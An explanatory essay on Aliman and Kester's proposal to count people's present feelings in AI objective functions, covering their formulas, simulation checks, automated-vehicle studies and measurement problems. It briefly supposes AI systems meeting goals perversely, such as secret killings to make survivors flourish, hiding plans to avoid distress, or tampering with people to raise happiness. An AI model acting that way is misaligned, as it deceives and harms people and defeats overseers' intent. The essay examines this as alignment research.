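# Whether AI objectives should count the present feelings of the people who judge outcomes

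## What would it mean to count present feelings in an AI's objective?

An AI system that chooses its own actions needs a rule for telling better results from worse ones, which researchers call an objective function. The function assigns a number to each outcome or action, and the system searches for the one with the highest number. Much work in AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that act in line with human values, concerns what should determine that number. An obvious candidate is future welfare, or how well people's lives go after the system has acted.

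In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), Nadisha-Marie Aliman of Utrecht University and Leon Kester of the Dutch research organisation TNO argue that future welfare should not be the only thing scored. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can handle any intellectual task a person can.) People feel something when they consider a possible outcome, and a function that scores only later lives ignores that feeling. In their example, designers ask a machine to make all people flourish, and it secretly kills people until the few who remain, knowing nothing about it, all flourish. The plan succeeds by the designers' measure, yet most people alive today would recoil from it. Aliman and Kester want that recoil to affect the score, and they call their framework augmented utilitarianism.

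Whether this is a good idea depends on what "utility" and "feeling" mean, and both words cover several different things.

### Utility, value and reward

Economists use "utility" in two senses, and the philosopher John Broome thinks this has done damage. His *Lessons from economics* explains that in welfare economics, a person's utility is her wellbeing, or what is good for her. A social welfare function, W(u₁, u₂, … uₙ), combines everyone's utilities into a single evaluation of a state of affairs. Broome says it could equally be called a "value function". If the function adds the utilities up, it is utilitarian.

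Elsewhere in economics, utility is a number that represents preferences. One thing has more utility than another for a person if and only if she prefers it, whether or not it is better for her. If she would rather give her savings to a stranger than keep them, giving them away has more utility for her, even if she is poorer and unhappier afterwards.

Confusing the two senses of utility can lead to miscalculations. Economists often define utility so that a person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. If that number also measured her wellbeing, a guaranteed hour of something good would be exactly as good for her as an even chance of two hours or none. Broome finds this implausible, because risk to a person's good may itself be bad for her. The same point applies to any AI system that maximises expected utility using numbers estimated from people's choices.

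In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error, a reward is a number the system receives at each step. A value function estimates the total reward the system can expect from a given position onwards. A chess program rewarded only for winning receives nothing for a strong position in the middle of a game, but that position has a high value. "Value function" therefore means a forecast here, whereas for Broome it means a ranking of how good things are overall. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the environment defines the rewards in reinforcement learning, and that they are part of the problem the system's designer has to solve. In ethical AI, the utility function is part of the designer's solution, and whoever writes it is responsible for what it omits.

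Objective functions also differ in what they take as input. Classical utilitarianism uses U(s′), where s′ is the state of the world that results. Robotics researchers use reward functions of this form, but also R(s, a, s′), which adds the starting state s and the action a. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester (2019) argue that U(s′) is not enough for ethical purposes. For example, if a town of 10,000 shrinks to 5,000 contented people, U(s′) is the same whether the other 5,000 moved away or died. They propose Uₓ(s, a, s′) instead, where x is a particular person judging the whole change.

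Adding s and a to the formula lets the score depend on how an outcome came about, and adding x lets it depend on who is judging. A designer could make the first change without the second. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that utility numbers assigned to whole human histories can express any ethical system whose preferences are complete and transitive, including rule-based ethics. A function could therefore penalise killing without taking anyone's feelings about killing into account. So the importance of how an outcome came about is not enough to justify counting feelings.

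### Affect, emotion, judgement and preference

*The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* (Anderson, Carleton and colleagues, 2019) describes affect, as psychologists use the term, with just two dimensions, valence (pleasant to unpleasant) and arousal (activated to deactivated). *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* calls these perhaps the most widely accepted dimensions in the field, although some theories propose as many as 27.

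Emotions are more specific than valence and arousal. Fear and anger are both typically unpleasant and highly aroused, as Anderson and colleagues note, but they feel different and have different causes and consequences. An AI system that recorded only valence and arousal could have trouble telling a frightened public from an angry one. Emotions are also usually about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) describes an influential account in which fear represents danger, anger a slight and sadness a loss, so an emotion can fit its object or not. The object need not be present. Imagining a bear giving chase can cause an emotion, as seeing one can, so people can have feelings now about a plan that nobody has carried out.

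A judgement is a person's considered view of a matter, and it can differ from their emotion. Grzankowski, in *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions*, gives the case of someone who judges a rollercoaster entirely safe but still fears it. Revising either the fear or the judgement would relieve the conflict, but until then an objective based on fear would score the ride differently from one based on judgement. Aliman and Kester maintain that affect, though not emotion, goes into every moral judgement. Even if they are right, feeling and judgement can still differ, because the affect that helps produce a judgement need not match the verdict.

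Preference is different again. It is a relation between options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* puts it, and a person can prefer one option while dreading both. This matters because most alignment work already consults living people, and what it collects is preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the standard method: observe what people choose, assume they are roughly maximising something, and infer a utility or reward function that would explain the choices. A common version assumes that the probability of a choice c follows the rule

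P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency. Two people who make the same choices, one cheerfully and the other in misery, supply identical data. Asking people what they prefer is therefore not yet a way of counting how they feel.

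### Instant, experienced, decision and predicted utility

Aliman and Kester borrow their vocabulary from *Back to Bentham?* (1997), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Wakker and Sarin. The paper starts from experienced utility, the pleasure and pain that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. Its basic unit is instant utility, how good or bad a single moment feels. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices. Predicted utility is a belief about how an outcome will feel.

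Their opening illustration is a man with profound amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have equal decision utility for him but different experienced utility.

People with normal memories can also choose more pain over less. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues report, 32 participants held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds in one trial. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. They went by remembered utility, the impression an episode leaves behind, which depends far more on the episode's peak and end than on its length.

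Predicted utility has its own errors. In two other experiments, people ate the same ice cream or yogurt, or heard the same music, repeatedly for a week, and they had failed to predict how their liking for it would change. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that many such mistakes come from judging a lasting state by the transition into it, as when people judge what being paraplegic is like by imagining the tragedy of becoming paraplegic. This is some reason for caution about having evaluators score transitions.

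Kahneman and colleagues define total utility as a way to add up experience over time. They assume that a neutral stretch of time changes nothing, that improving any moment never makes the whole worse, and that replacing one stretch with a better one always improves the whole. These assumptions imply that total utility ranks episodes by the integral ∫ v(u(t)) dt, where u(t) is instant utility at time t and v is a function that never decreases and is zero for a neutral moment. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that a benevolent social planner could use total utility as an objective function, but only where a separate value judgement has established that pleasure and pain are the relevant test.

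In this scheme, a present reaction to a plan is the instant utility of considering it. Someone might expect her grandchildren to be happy in a city run by machines (high predicted utility) and vote for it (high decision utility), yet feel uneasy whenever she thinks about it (low instant utility, now). Aliman and Kester do not always separate how a future feels to think about today from how it would feel to live in. They appeal to people's current mental states, but the most basic form of their method would rely on predicted utility, people's beliefs about how a scenario would feel from the inside. They would then use virtual reality to get closer to the instant utility of living in it. The argument about the secret killings depends on how people feel today, because the survivors in that scenario are flourishing.

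### Whose feeling, and does anyone have it?

An evaluator is a living person whose feeling or judgement about a possible outcome is consulted. The people affected are those whose lives the outcome changes. Aliman and Kester call their evaluators "experiencers", which can mislead, because these people experience a simulation of the outcome, in the mind or with the help of technology, and may never live through the outcome itself. Evaluators can also be among the people affected, as when a town votes on its own hospital. People not yet born can gain or lose from a decision, but they cannot be evaluators because they have no reaction to it now.

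There is also a difference between a feeling that someone has and a feeling she would have if somebody showed her the plan. In the case of the secret killings, the survivors feel no distress at the plan because they don't know about it, so only the distress they would feel if they knew can count against it. An objective that subtracted only actual distress would also give the system a reason to keep its plans secret, since people become distressed when they learn of them.

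Hypothetical reactions have problems of their own. Nobody can measure one directly. A researcher can show people a simulation of a plan and record what they feel, but those feelings are actual, and the system must still estimate reactions to the vast number of plans that nobody has been shown. It must also settle how the evaluator is shown a plan, including whether it is presented in a paragraph or in virtual reality, whether the benefits or the deaths are described first, and whether the evaluator has a minute or a day to think. These choices may well change what evaluators feel, so they become part of the objective.

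### What the grief over a graveyard could count for

Suppose an AI system is planning a dam. The reservoir will benefit 40,000 people who move to the valley later. It will also flood a graveyard, and 2,000 present residents grieve at the prospect. The system's objective could account for their grief in any of three ways.

An AI's objective could treat present feelings as a standard for judging outcomes. The flooding would then be a worse outcome simply because current residents grieve over it. In the purest version, the evaluators' reactions determine the whole score, and the benefit to later residents counts only to the extent that it pleases or moves people living now. A milder version gives some weight to present reactions and the rest to future welfare.

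Present feelings could count as evidence. Sadness represents a loss, so if people grieve over a plan that would disturb a graveyard, their grief is a reason for the system to look for a loss. Perhaps scattered families still meet there, or perhaps the town promised its dead an undisturbed resting place. Once the system has found what is at stake, it counts that directly in the score, and the grief has no further weight as evidence. If there turns out to be no loss, the grief never had any weight as evidence.

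An AI's objective could instead count present feelings as part of a person's welfare. Grief harms the person who feels it, as a broken leg would, and the objective would weigh that harm by how deep the grief is and how long it lasts.

In the plain version of the case, all three roles weigh against the dam, so they are easy to confuse. Changing the facts shows how they differ.

| Change to the case | Grief as standard | Grief as evidence | Grief as welfare |
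|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown to the mourners, the town moved the graves decades ago | Still counts, unless the function uses only informed reactions | Counts for much less: the supposed loss is partly an error | Counts in full while it lasts |
| Engineers flood the graveyard secretly and no mourner ever learns of it | Counts only if the function uses hypothetical reactions | What the mourners would feel still indicates a loss | Counts for nothing: nobody grieves |
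| The grief fades within a month | Counts at the strength it has when the system consults people | Changes little: people also get over real losses | Counts for one month of pain |

Utilitarianism already counts the grief as a loss of welfare. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents it as a combination of two claims: an act is right if and only if it brings about the best available state of the world, and the goodness of a state is the sum of everyone's utility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* adds that everyone's interests matter equally. The sum therefore includes the mourners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grief lowers each mourner's wellbeing by 3 units and the reservoir raises each later resident's by 1 unit. The total loss is 6,000 and the total gain is 40,000, so the utilitarian builds the dam. If the grief lowered each mourner's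 wellbeing by 25 units, the loss would be 50,000 and the utilitarian would not build it. A function that ignored the grief would have to count only the later residents, or only people's lives after the mourning was over. Aliman and Kester describe their target in a similar way, as a measure tied to future selves or future people, which is narrower than utilitarianism.

So the disagreement is mainly about the other two roles. A utilitarian can accept grief as evidence, but only of a loss of welfare that the sum has missed. Someone who thinks a graveyard can matter apart from anyone's welfare will want grief to count as evidence of that kind of loss too. Grief as a standard is harder for a utilitarian to accept. Once the sum includes the pain and every loss the pain helped to uncover, a utilitarian sees nothing left to add. Adding the grief again would be double counting, like a flat-hunter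 giving separate points for a central location and a short commute.

Aliman and Kester lean towards treating feelings as the standard. In *Requisite Variety* they compute utility from the evaluator's mental state, and they treat the ethical intuitions of most people in a society as the ground truth that a utility function should match. But they also want to use virtual reality to correct distortions in how people imagine the future, which suggests that a first reaction can be mistaken. The two positions are consistent if the standard is the reaction people would have after a faithful simulation, rather than the one they have today. In that case, the residents' present grief is only evidence of that better-informed reaction, and the system could override it.

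## Who proposed it, and how would the function be built and measured?

Aliman and Kester developed their proposal in a series of papers in 2019, while Aliman was a doctoral student at Utrecht. In the earliest, *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*, they argue that people who want to govern advanced AI have to state their ethical views in numbers, because a machine can only maximise something it can compute. They call the result an ethical goal function. They would rather have a society write this function openly, using findings about moral judgement from neuroscience and psychology, than have a machine learn it from human behaviour, as many alignment researchers try to do.

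### The perspectival fallacy

Aliman and Kester's argument starts from stories in which a machine carries out an instruction too literally. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine asked to make us happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. AI researchers call this perverse instantiation, which means meeting a goal as literally stated but in a way the people who set it would reject. Aliman and Kester think two separate mistakes lie behind such stories.

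One mistake is choosing a bad goal. Happiness is only part of wellbeing, and psychologists have fuller measures, such as PERMA, which covers positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. A person with electrodes in her brain might score well on positive emotions, but it is hard to see how she would on the other four. A better measure would therefore count against the electrodes.

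No measure of wellbeing, however good, would count against the secret killings, because everyone left alive really does flourish. Aliman and Kester's diagnosis of that case can be set out in five steps:

1. People today call the outcome perverse.
2. They say so from where they stand now, and the word expresses how the plan strikes them.
3. The objective function scores only how future people, or their own future selves, will fare.
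4. Their present verdict therefore never enters the score.
5. So they wrote the function as if they were remote observers, and then condemned its result as people with feelings about it.

They call this mismatch the "perspectival fallacy of utility assignment" and propose making utility depend on the mental states of the people who assign it. They also attribute a well-known puzzle in population ethics to this fallacy.

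Steps 1 to 4 are hard to dispute, because a function that takes only future states as input leaves out everyone's present verdict. But it isn't clear that anyone has made an error in reasoning, as the word "fallacy" suggests. The five steps show that the function and the verdict disagree, but not that the function should take the reaction as an input. A committed utilitarian could keep the function and conclude that the reaction is mistaken, or a designer could accept the reaction and repair the function by adding a penalty for killing.

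*Requisite Variety* adds a reason from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. According to the good regulator theorem, anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. Aliman and Kester infer that a function meant to respect human ethical intuitions must be a model of those intuitions. They then imagine an attacker who knows human morality well and searches for cases that the function gets wrong. If two cases differ in a feature that changes how people feel about them, and the function has no input for that feature, it will score them alike, and the attacker will have found an error. Aliman and Kester hold that affect goes into every moral judgement, so a function with no affective inputs is likely to make such errors.

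This gets closer, but it still proves less than they need. The attack shows that the function must account for whatever affects people's verdicts, such as who acted, whether they kept it secret, and whether the victims agreed. Those features can be inputs themselves. Affect has to be an input only when verdicts on the same case differ because feelings differ. Some of those differences are worth tracking, as when one resident loves a place and another has never visited it. But few designers would want the AI system to follow someone who condemns a plan because she slept badly the night before.

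### A function with a person in it

In place of the outcome-only U(s′), Aliman and Kester compute Uₓ(s, a, s′) from the evaluator's mental state:

Uₓ(s, a, s′) = vₓ(mₓ((s, a, s′), Bₓ, Pₓ, Eₓ))

The dam from the previous section shows what each symbol stands for.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the case of the dam |
|---|---|---|
| x | The evaluator | A resident whose mother lies in the graveyard |
| s | The starting state | The valley as it is |
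| a | The action | Flooding it |
| s′ | The resulting state | A reservoir, and 40,000 newcomers who benefit |
| Bₓ | Signals from inside x's body, which she experiences as affect | A tight chest, a bad night's sleep |
| Pₓ | Her prior experience | Her memory of the funeral |
| Eₓ | Signals from her surroundings | The room, the screen, the neighbour crying beside her |
| mₓ | The function that gives her mental state, from everything above | Grief, anger, a thought about fairness |
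| vₓ | A transformation of that mental state into a number | Whatever rule turns the grief, anger and thought into, say, −7 |

The score depends heavily on the transformation vₓ, but Aliman and Kester say little about it. It is to be "scientifically determined", and x chooses it. A mental state contains more than affect, so vₓ could pick out different parts of it. If vₓ picks out valence, the resident's grief determines the score. If it picks out her considered verdict, her grief matters only to the extent that it shaped the verdict. Both versions fit the formula, so someone could accept it and still deny that feelings should count.

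Bₓ, Pₓ and Eₓ appear on the right-hand side of the formula but not among the inputs on the left. Aliman and Kester assume for simplicity that all three stay fixed while a person evaluates a plan, but they will change over a week. The same woman could score the same flood −7 when tired and −4 when rested, and the notation Uₓ(s, a, s′) doesn't specify which number the system should use. Aliman and Kester recognise that utility changes over time and briefly add a time t to the inputs. They then drop it, assuming that regular updates will catch any change in moral opinion that matters.

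### The practical version

Aliman and Kester call this first formula naive. To use it, people would have to imagine or watch every transition the AI system might bring about and put a number on each. They therefore propose an approximation that a society could build in four stages. People first agree on how they will later check whether the function works. They then agree on a list, O, of measurable parameters that matter in the area concerned, which can include affective, cultural, social and legal information. Each person builds a personal function from items on the list. Finally, someone adds the personal functions together:

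U_Total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Here n indexes the N participants, and i indexes the clusters of related parameters, Cᵢ. The function fᵢⁿ describes how person n's concern changes as Cᵢ changes, for example linearly, or steeply at first and then levelling off. The weight wᵢⁿ is the share of person n's concern that goes to Cᵢ, and each person's weights add up to 1.

For example, a society might have two people, Ana and Ben, and a list of two clusters, water supply and present distress. The dam scores 8 on water supply and −6 on distress, and both people use straight lines with a slope of 1. Ana gives water a weight of 0.7 and distress 0.3, so her total is 5.6 − 1.8 = 3.8. Ben gives water a weight of 1 and distress a weight of 0, so his total is 8. The society's total is therefore 11.8. If the distress deepens to −10, Ana's total falls to 2.6 and the society's to 10.6. But if Ana had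 chosen Ben's weights, the society's total would be 16 however distressed anyone was.

People have to agree only on the list, the way of adding up and the eventual check, not on the weights, so present affect may receive no weight at all. That is a large concession, since the authors began by arguing that it is a mistake to leave out present mental states. They could reply that present attitudes are still in the function because people in the present chose the weights. But the same is true of any objective that people choose for themselves, including U(s′) if a society voted to adopt it.

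The approximation can also miss what an evaluator feels about the whole change, including how it comes about. Aliman and Kester define a state as a list of values, one for each parameter in O, so an affective parameter describes how people feel in the state before or after the action. An evaluator's feeling about the change itself is a different quantity, and the sum includes it only if someone adds it to the list.

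They also allow a group of representative experts, for example from the legislature, to write the function on everyone's behalf. Most of the people whose feelings motivated the argument would then not be evaluators.

### Checking the function with a film

Before anyone deploys the system, Aliman and Kester suggest, a representative group could experience selected futures as films, immersive audio stories or, later, virtual reality. Researchers would follow each viewer's valence from beginning to end and add it up:

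U_TotalAS(s, a, s′) ≈ Σₙ ∫ Iₙ(t) dt

Iₙ(t) is the valence that person n feels at time t. The integral runs from the start of the simulation to its end, and the sum covers all viewers. AS stands for "artificially simulated".

Suppose three people watch a ten-minute film of the dam, and their feelings are measured on a scale from −1 to +1. Two feel −0.5 throughout and the third feels +0.2. Their feelings add up to −0.8 for each minute, so the dam scores −8. If the director slows the film to twenty minutes and the viewers feel the same throughout, the dam scores −16, although nothing about the dam has changed. A more upsetting plan could score better than the dam if its film were shorter, since five minutes at a total of −1.2 per minute comes to −6.

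The integral comes from Kahneman and his co-authors. It makes good sense in their work because they measure the duration of the experience they want to evaluate. A hand kept in cold water for twice as long hurts for twice as long. In a simulation, the measured duration is the length of the film, and a film covering fifty years of a valley's future might last ten minutes or two hours.

An obvious fix is to divide by the running time and compare averages, but then adding mild unpleasantness can improve a score. If a five-minute film scores −1.2 per minute, adding five more minutes at −0.4 raises its average to −0.8, even though viewers sit through all the original unpleasantness and more. Most participants in the cold-water experiment made a similar choice when they asked to repeat the longer trial, but few people would want to build that choice into a formula.

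Another repair is to give every film the same length. This removes the problem of running time, but the score still depends on the editing. Suppose a viewer feels −1 per minute while watching the secret killings and +0.5 per minute while watching the survivors flourish. A ten-minute film with two minutes of killing scores −2 + 4 = +2. With five minutes of killing, it scores −5 + 2.5 = −2.5. Both films could be accurate. If the editor instead gave each event screen time in proportion to its real duration, the killings would almost vanish, because they take a few years and the flourishing could go on for centuries. The plan would then pass the check that Aliman and Kester designed to catch it.

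The viewers' reactions also depend on whose perspective the simulation gives them. The earliest paper describes "a simulated first-person experience of future states of the world". A viewer who experienced the future as one of the survivors would know nothing about the killings and would feel fine. For viewers to feel horror, the simulation has to show them something that the people in it never learn. The formula allows this, since a is one of its inputs, but the simulation then no longer shows what living in that future would be like.

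### The feedback loop and the claim to be descriptive

Because mental states change, Aliman and Kester want society to rewrite the function at regular intervals, much as it holds elections. In what they call a socio-technological feedback loop, a society writes a function, an AI system acts on it, and people compare the results with a measure they agreed on at the start, then revise the function. The measure might be wellbeing or satisfaction with the AI system over time. Welfare therefore comes back in after deployment, as one test of whether the function was a good one.

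Aliman and Kester also hope that the loop will reduce moral disagreement. They suggest that in a society where everyone is doing well, people's experiences will become more alike, and their intuitions may follow. This is possible, but it makes the check harder to interpret, because a rising satisfaction score could mean either that the system has got better or that people have got used to it.

According to Aliman and Kester, the framework identifies what a society should want an AI system to do if that society wants to maximise expected utility, as the society itself defines it. They say it is not a theory of what anyone ought to do. This is a fair description of part of the framework, because explaining how to pursue a goal doesn't endorse the goal. But the framework also adds people's scores together, gives each person the same total weight and lets only living people take part. These are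 decisions about who should count and how, and no study of moral psychology can settle them. A society could decide otherwise, and the decisions would need defending.

In a later book chapter, *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) go further in the same direction. They describe the framework as an "empty structured scaffold" that its users fill in. The scaffold has places for parameters about the perceiver who judges, the agent, the action and the patient, meaning whoever the action is done to. Users may leave any of these places blank, and leaving the perceiver blank also leaves out every present feeling.

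The scaffold doesn't accept every moral theory, however. Aliman and Kester flag classical utilitarian functions as unsafe for high-stakes AI, on the ground that impossibility theorems apply to them. Because it rules out one of the best-known moral theories for these uses, the framework isn't purely descriptive. The 2022 chapter also puts much more stress on error. In *Requisite Variety*, Aliman and Kester had taken most people's intuitions as the ground truth, but in the chapter they hold that people can always be wrong about morality and that any model of it is provisional. If people can be wrong, their present reactions look more like evidence and less like the standard, which strengthens the case for revising the function.

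Feelings return near the end of the chapter in a different role. Because an AI system can work much faster than people, it can do damage before anyone understands its messages. Aliman and Kester suggest that future systems might monitor, in real time, the people who work with them, using signals such as arousal and ratings of valence. A system could then respond to a rising heart rate, for example, by adjusting its communication as it works. This is quite different from asking the public how they feel about a future and scoring that future accordingly.

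### What became of it: a goal function for cars

Kester's group has since applied the framework to automated vehicles. In the most developed attempt, *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues recruited 89 people on a Dutch campus, most of them students, and kept the data from 87. Each participant answered 24 questions about a vehicle in an unavoidable dilemma. Each question offered a choice between two actions and doing nothing, and described each action in a table with six rows: physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility, how much of a full life the person at risk had lived, legality and environmental harm.

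The researchers then estimated the weights from the choices using a multinomial logit model, a standard tool in economics. It assumes that an option with a higher score is more likely to be chosen, and finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The finished goal function has two stages. If one action risks death or serious injury and the other risks at most a minor injury, the vehicle takes the milder one. If both fall in the same severity band, it takes the action with the higher weighted score. The model correctly predicted 63.8 percent of the choices held back from the fitting. Participants rarely chose to do nothing, so guessing at random between the two actions would have been right about half the time.

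None of the six rows records what the evaluator feels. Psychological harm covers distress to victims and people close to them, which is part of their welfare. The first function fitted within this framework therefore gives present feelings no weight of their own, which the 2019 formula allowed.

The weights can also make the vehicle choose a death over a serious injury. In the dangerous scenarios, a serious injury contributes +0.455 to the score and a death −0.697, while a severe violation of the law by the vehicle subtracts about 1.87. Suppose that one action seriously injures someone through a severe violation, and the other kills someone legally, with everything else equal. The injury scores 0.455 − 1.87 = −1.415 and the death scores −0.697. Both fall in the same band of harm, so the vehicle chooses the death. The function was fitted to participants' choices, but it is doubtful that most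 of them would accept this result if asked about it directly.

The way researchers present a dilemma can also affect how people judge it. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025), 103 people saw traffic dilemmas as simple drawings and 101 saw them as 3D animations. Both groups rated the relevance of various moral considerations from 1 to 5. In low-risk scenarios, damage to the car averaged 3.81 with drawings and 3.14 with animations, while physical harm to people averaged 3.58 with drawings and 3.77 with animations. The researchers studied the two groups about a year apart, and the animations differed from the drawings in colour, movement, depth and detail, so we can't tell which of these differences changed the ratings. The result is still a problem for a method that would show people films of the future, because the medium alone may change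 what the objective contains.

In the same study, Gros and colleagues chose animation over virtual reality because they wanted participants to watch from a detached viewpoint. They appeal to John Rawls's idea of choosing impartially and warn that too much emotional arousal can bias judgement. The project began with the opposite position. In 2019, Aliman and Kester blamed detachment for producing perverse objectives and recommended virtual reality as a cure. Both positions can be defended. *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026), a doctoral thesis that Kester co-supervised, keeps the feedback loop and the goal function, and builds the function from moral attributes that people weigh in experiments.

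### Measuring what a viewer feels

The simulation check needs a running record of each viewer's valence. A researcher can ask viewers, attach sensors to them or film their faces.

The simplest way to measure viewers' feelings is to ask. A viewer can turn a dial as the film plays, or give a rating at the end. The dial comes closer to what the formula requires, but attending to one's feelings for ten minutes may change them. A rating at the end measures remembered utility, which depends mostly on the peak and the ending, so it can't replace the integral. With either method, viewers may use the scale differently, or report what they think the researcher wants to hear.

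Sensors avoid some of this. For example, sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, and this response follows arousal within seconds. But thrilled and terrified people both sweat, so skin conductance is a much better measure of how strongly someone is reacting than of whether the reaction is pleasant. The formula needs that second quantity, valence, with the right sign.

Many companies have sold software that they say reads feelings from faces, but psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that facial movements are an unreliable guide to what a particular person feels. Angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but they mostly don't scowl, and people also scowl when concentrating. A 2021 study of six million online videos, led by Alan Cowen, found that particular expressions tend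 to go with similar situations across much of the world. The two findings are compatible, because expressions can follow situations on average and still mislead in the individual case, and a situation isn't a feeling. A weak average link might be enough for a total over thousands of viewers if the errors cancelled out, but they wouldn't cancel if people in some cultures show less on their faces than others. Barrett's objection is particularly awkward for Aliman and Kester, because their account of moral judgement relies heavily on her theory of emotion.

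Whatever the method, an AI system would have to predict how people would react to plans that nobody has filmed. Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, tested whether video models could predict viewers' emotional reactions. They collected 61,046 short videos and removed the sound so that music wouldn't affect how viewers felt. An average of 13 paid online workers watched each video, picked the emotions it evoked most strongly from a list of 27, and rated the intensity of each from 1 to 10. The researchers kept the full distribution of answers because a video that frightens most viewers may amuse some.

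A prediction counted as correct if the model's top emotion was among the three strongest in the human answers. The best model was correct for 68.9 percent of the videos, compared with 35.7 percent for guessing "amusement" every time and 11.1 percent for guessing at random.

A second dataset dealt with valence. For each pair of videos, nine workers said which was more pleasant, and Mazeika and colleagues kept the pair only if at least eight agreed. The best model picked the more pleasant video in 86.7 percent of pairs. It put sets of three or four videos in the right order 44.6 percent of the time, against 17 percent by chance. The researchers also tried to predict the comparisons from people's emotion ratings alone. They were right 51 percent of the time using only joy, which is about chance, and 89.6 percent of the time using all 27 emotions. Valence seems to be recoverable from detailed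 emotion ratings, but a single "positive" emotion predicts it poorly.

These accuracy figures are for video models from 2022. Current models would very likely do better, but the data would still have limits. The researchers made the task cleaner by discarding pairs on which people disagreed, but a public objective most needs guidance where people disagree. Mazeika and colleagues say that their workers may not represent a broad range of cultures, and they discourage using the data in deployed systems. The workers were also reporting how they felt while watching something, which can differ from how they felt about its happening. For example, footage of a successful operation may be horrible to watch, but most viewers would still be glad that the surgeon operated.

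The learned scores also lack the natural zero that the integral in the simulation check requires. The model learns a score f for each video from differences, so that f(x₂) − f(x₁) reflects how likely people are to find the second video more pleasant. Adding 100 to every score leaves these differences unchanged. But if a neutral minute counts as +100 instead of 0, the longest film gets the highest total because of its length.

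### Adding one person's feelings to another's

Even with a perfect record of each viewer's valence, the check could still go wrong, because adding the records together assumes that 0.1 on one person's scale is the same amount of feeling as 0.1 on another's. In the dam film, two viewers feel −0.5 and one feels +0.2, so the total is −0.8 per minute. But the third viewer may be reserved, and what she calls +0.2 may be a joy that the others would call +1.2. On their scale the total would be −0.5 − 0.5 + 1.2 = +0.2, and the dam would pass. The researcher couldn't tell from her reports, because she would rank her own moments in the same order and give the same dial readings either way.

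In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could settle comparisons of this kind, and many economists since have tried to do without them. If he is right and nothing limits how people's scales relate, the sum is useless whenever viewers disagree about whether a plan feels good or bad, because a large enough adjustment to one side's scale can always reverse the sum's sign.

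Few people believe that scales of feeling can differ without limit from one person to another. A man on fire surely feels worse than a woman with a mild headache. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 how to use such partial knowledge: let each person's scale vary within limits, and trust a result only if it holds across every variation. Suppose that each of the three viewers could be understating or overstating their feelings by a factor of up to two. The most favourable case for the dam halves the two negative feelings and doubles the positive one, which gives −0.25 − 0.25 + 0.4 = −0.1. The total is still negative, so the verdict against the dam holds. If the margin were narrow enough, the sign would change within the range, and the feelings wouldn't settle the matter. Aliman and Kester's integral returns a single number in both cases, which doesn't show whether the verdict would hold.

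Researchers could also try to put everyone on a common scale. They might rescale each person's readings so that her worst moment is −1 and her best is +1, but this treats a person who is never more than slightly moved as if she felt as strongly as anyone else. They might instead have all the viewers rate a shared experience, such as holding a hand in cold water, and use it as the reference point. That works if cold water feels equally bad to everyone, which is itself a comparison between people.

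The weighted sum avoids the difficulty by sharing out influence instead of measuring feeling. Each person's weights add up to 1, and Aliman and Kester compare the procedure to voting. Everyone would have equal influence if they also limited the range of the functions fᵢⁿ, but they don't. Without that limit, Ana could double her influence by choosing a line twice as steep. Equal influence is a respectable principle, but it would give a mourner who would never get over the flooding the same say as a neighbour who would rather keep the view.

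### What exaggeration would achieve

Adding up how strongly people say they feel rewards anyone who exaggerates. Suppose the third viewer wants the dam and knows how the check works. She turns her dial to +1 instead of +0.2, which raises the total from −0.8 to 0. The other two notice and turn theirs to −1, and the total falls to −1. With everyone at an extreme, the total is the number of viewers in favour minus the number against, so it no longer measures how strongly they feel, which is what the researchers wanted to know.

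Sensors make it harder to lie about feelings, but they don't remove the reward for having stronger ones. People can sincerely work themselves up before a screening, and a campaign group could help them do it. Someone who has learned to stay calm when hearing bad news would also count for less than someone who hasn't, even if neither lies.

Some rules are harder to exploit. If the researchers used the middle viewer's valence instead of the total, the dam would score −0.5 per minute, and none of the three viewers could gain by exaggerating in the direction they already lean. The rule resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly people at the extremes feel, so the score would be the same if the viewer at +0.2 had been ecstatic. Researchers could also ask people to compare two plans, as Mazeika and colleagues did with videos. Participants would then have no intensity rating to exaggerate,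 but researchers would learn little about intensity from each answer. They can recover some of that information from the trade-offs people make when choosing between packages, as in the vehicle study. But a participant who wants the environment to weigh more can still reject every option that harms it, whatever else is at stake.

Unlike the people who rated Mazeika and colleagues' videos, who had no stake in which clip was rated more pleasant, residents watching a film of their own valley under water would care about the result and know how their dial ratings would be used.

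## Would present feelings stop an AI from meeting its goals in unwanted ways?

Aliman and Kester want the objective to include present feelings so that an AI system can't satisfy the wording of a goal while doing something its designers would hate. But an objective made of feelings can fail in the same way. An earlier proposal would have rewarded machines for making people happy, and its author eventually agreed that such a machine would have a reason to tamper with people.

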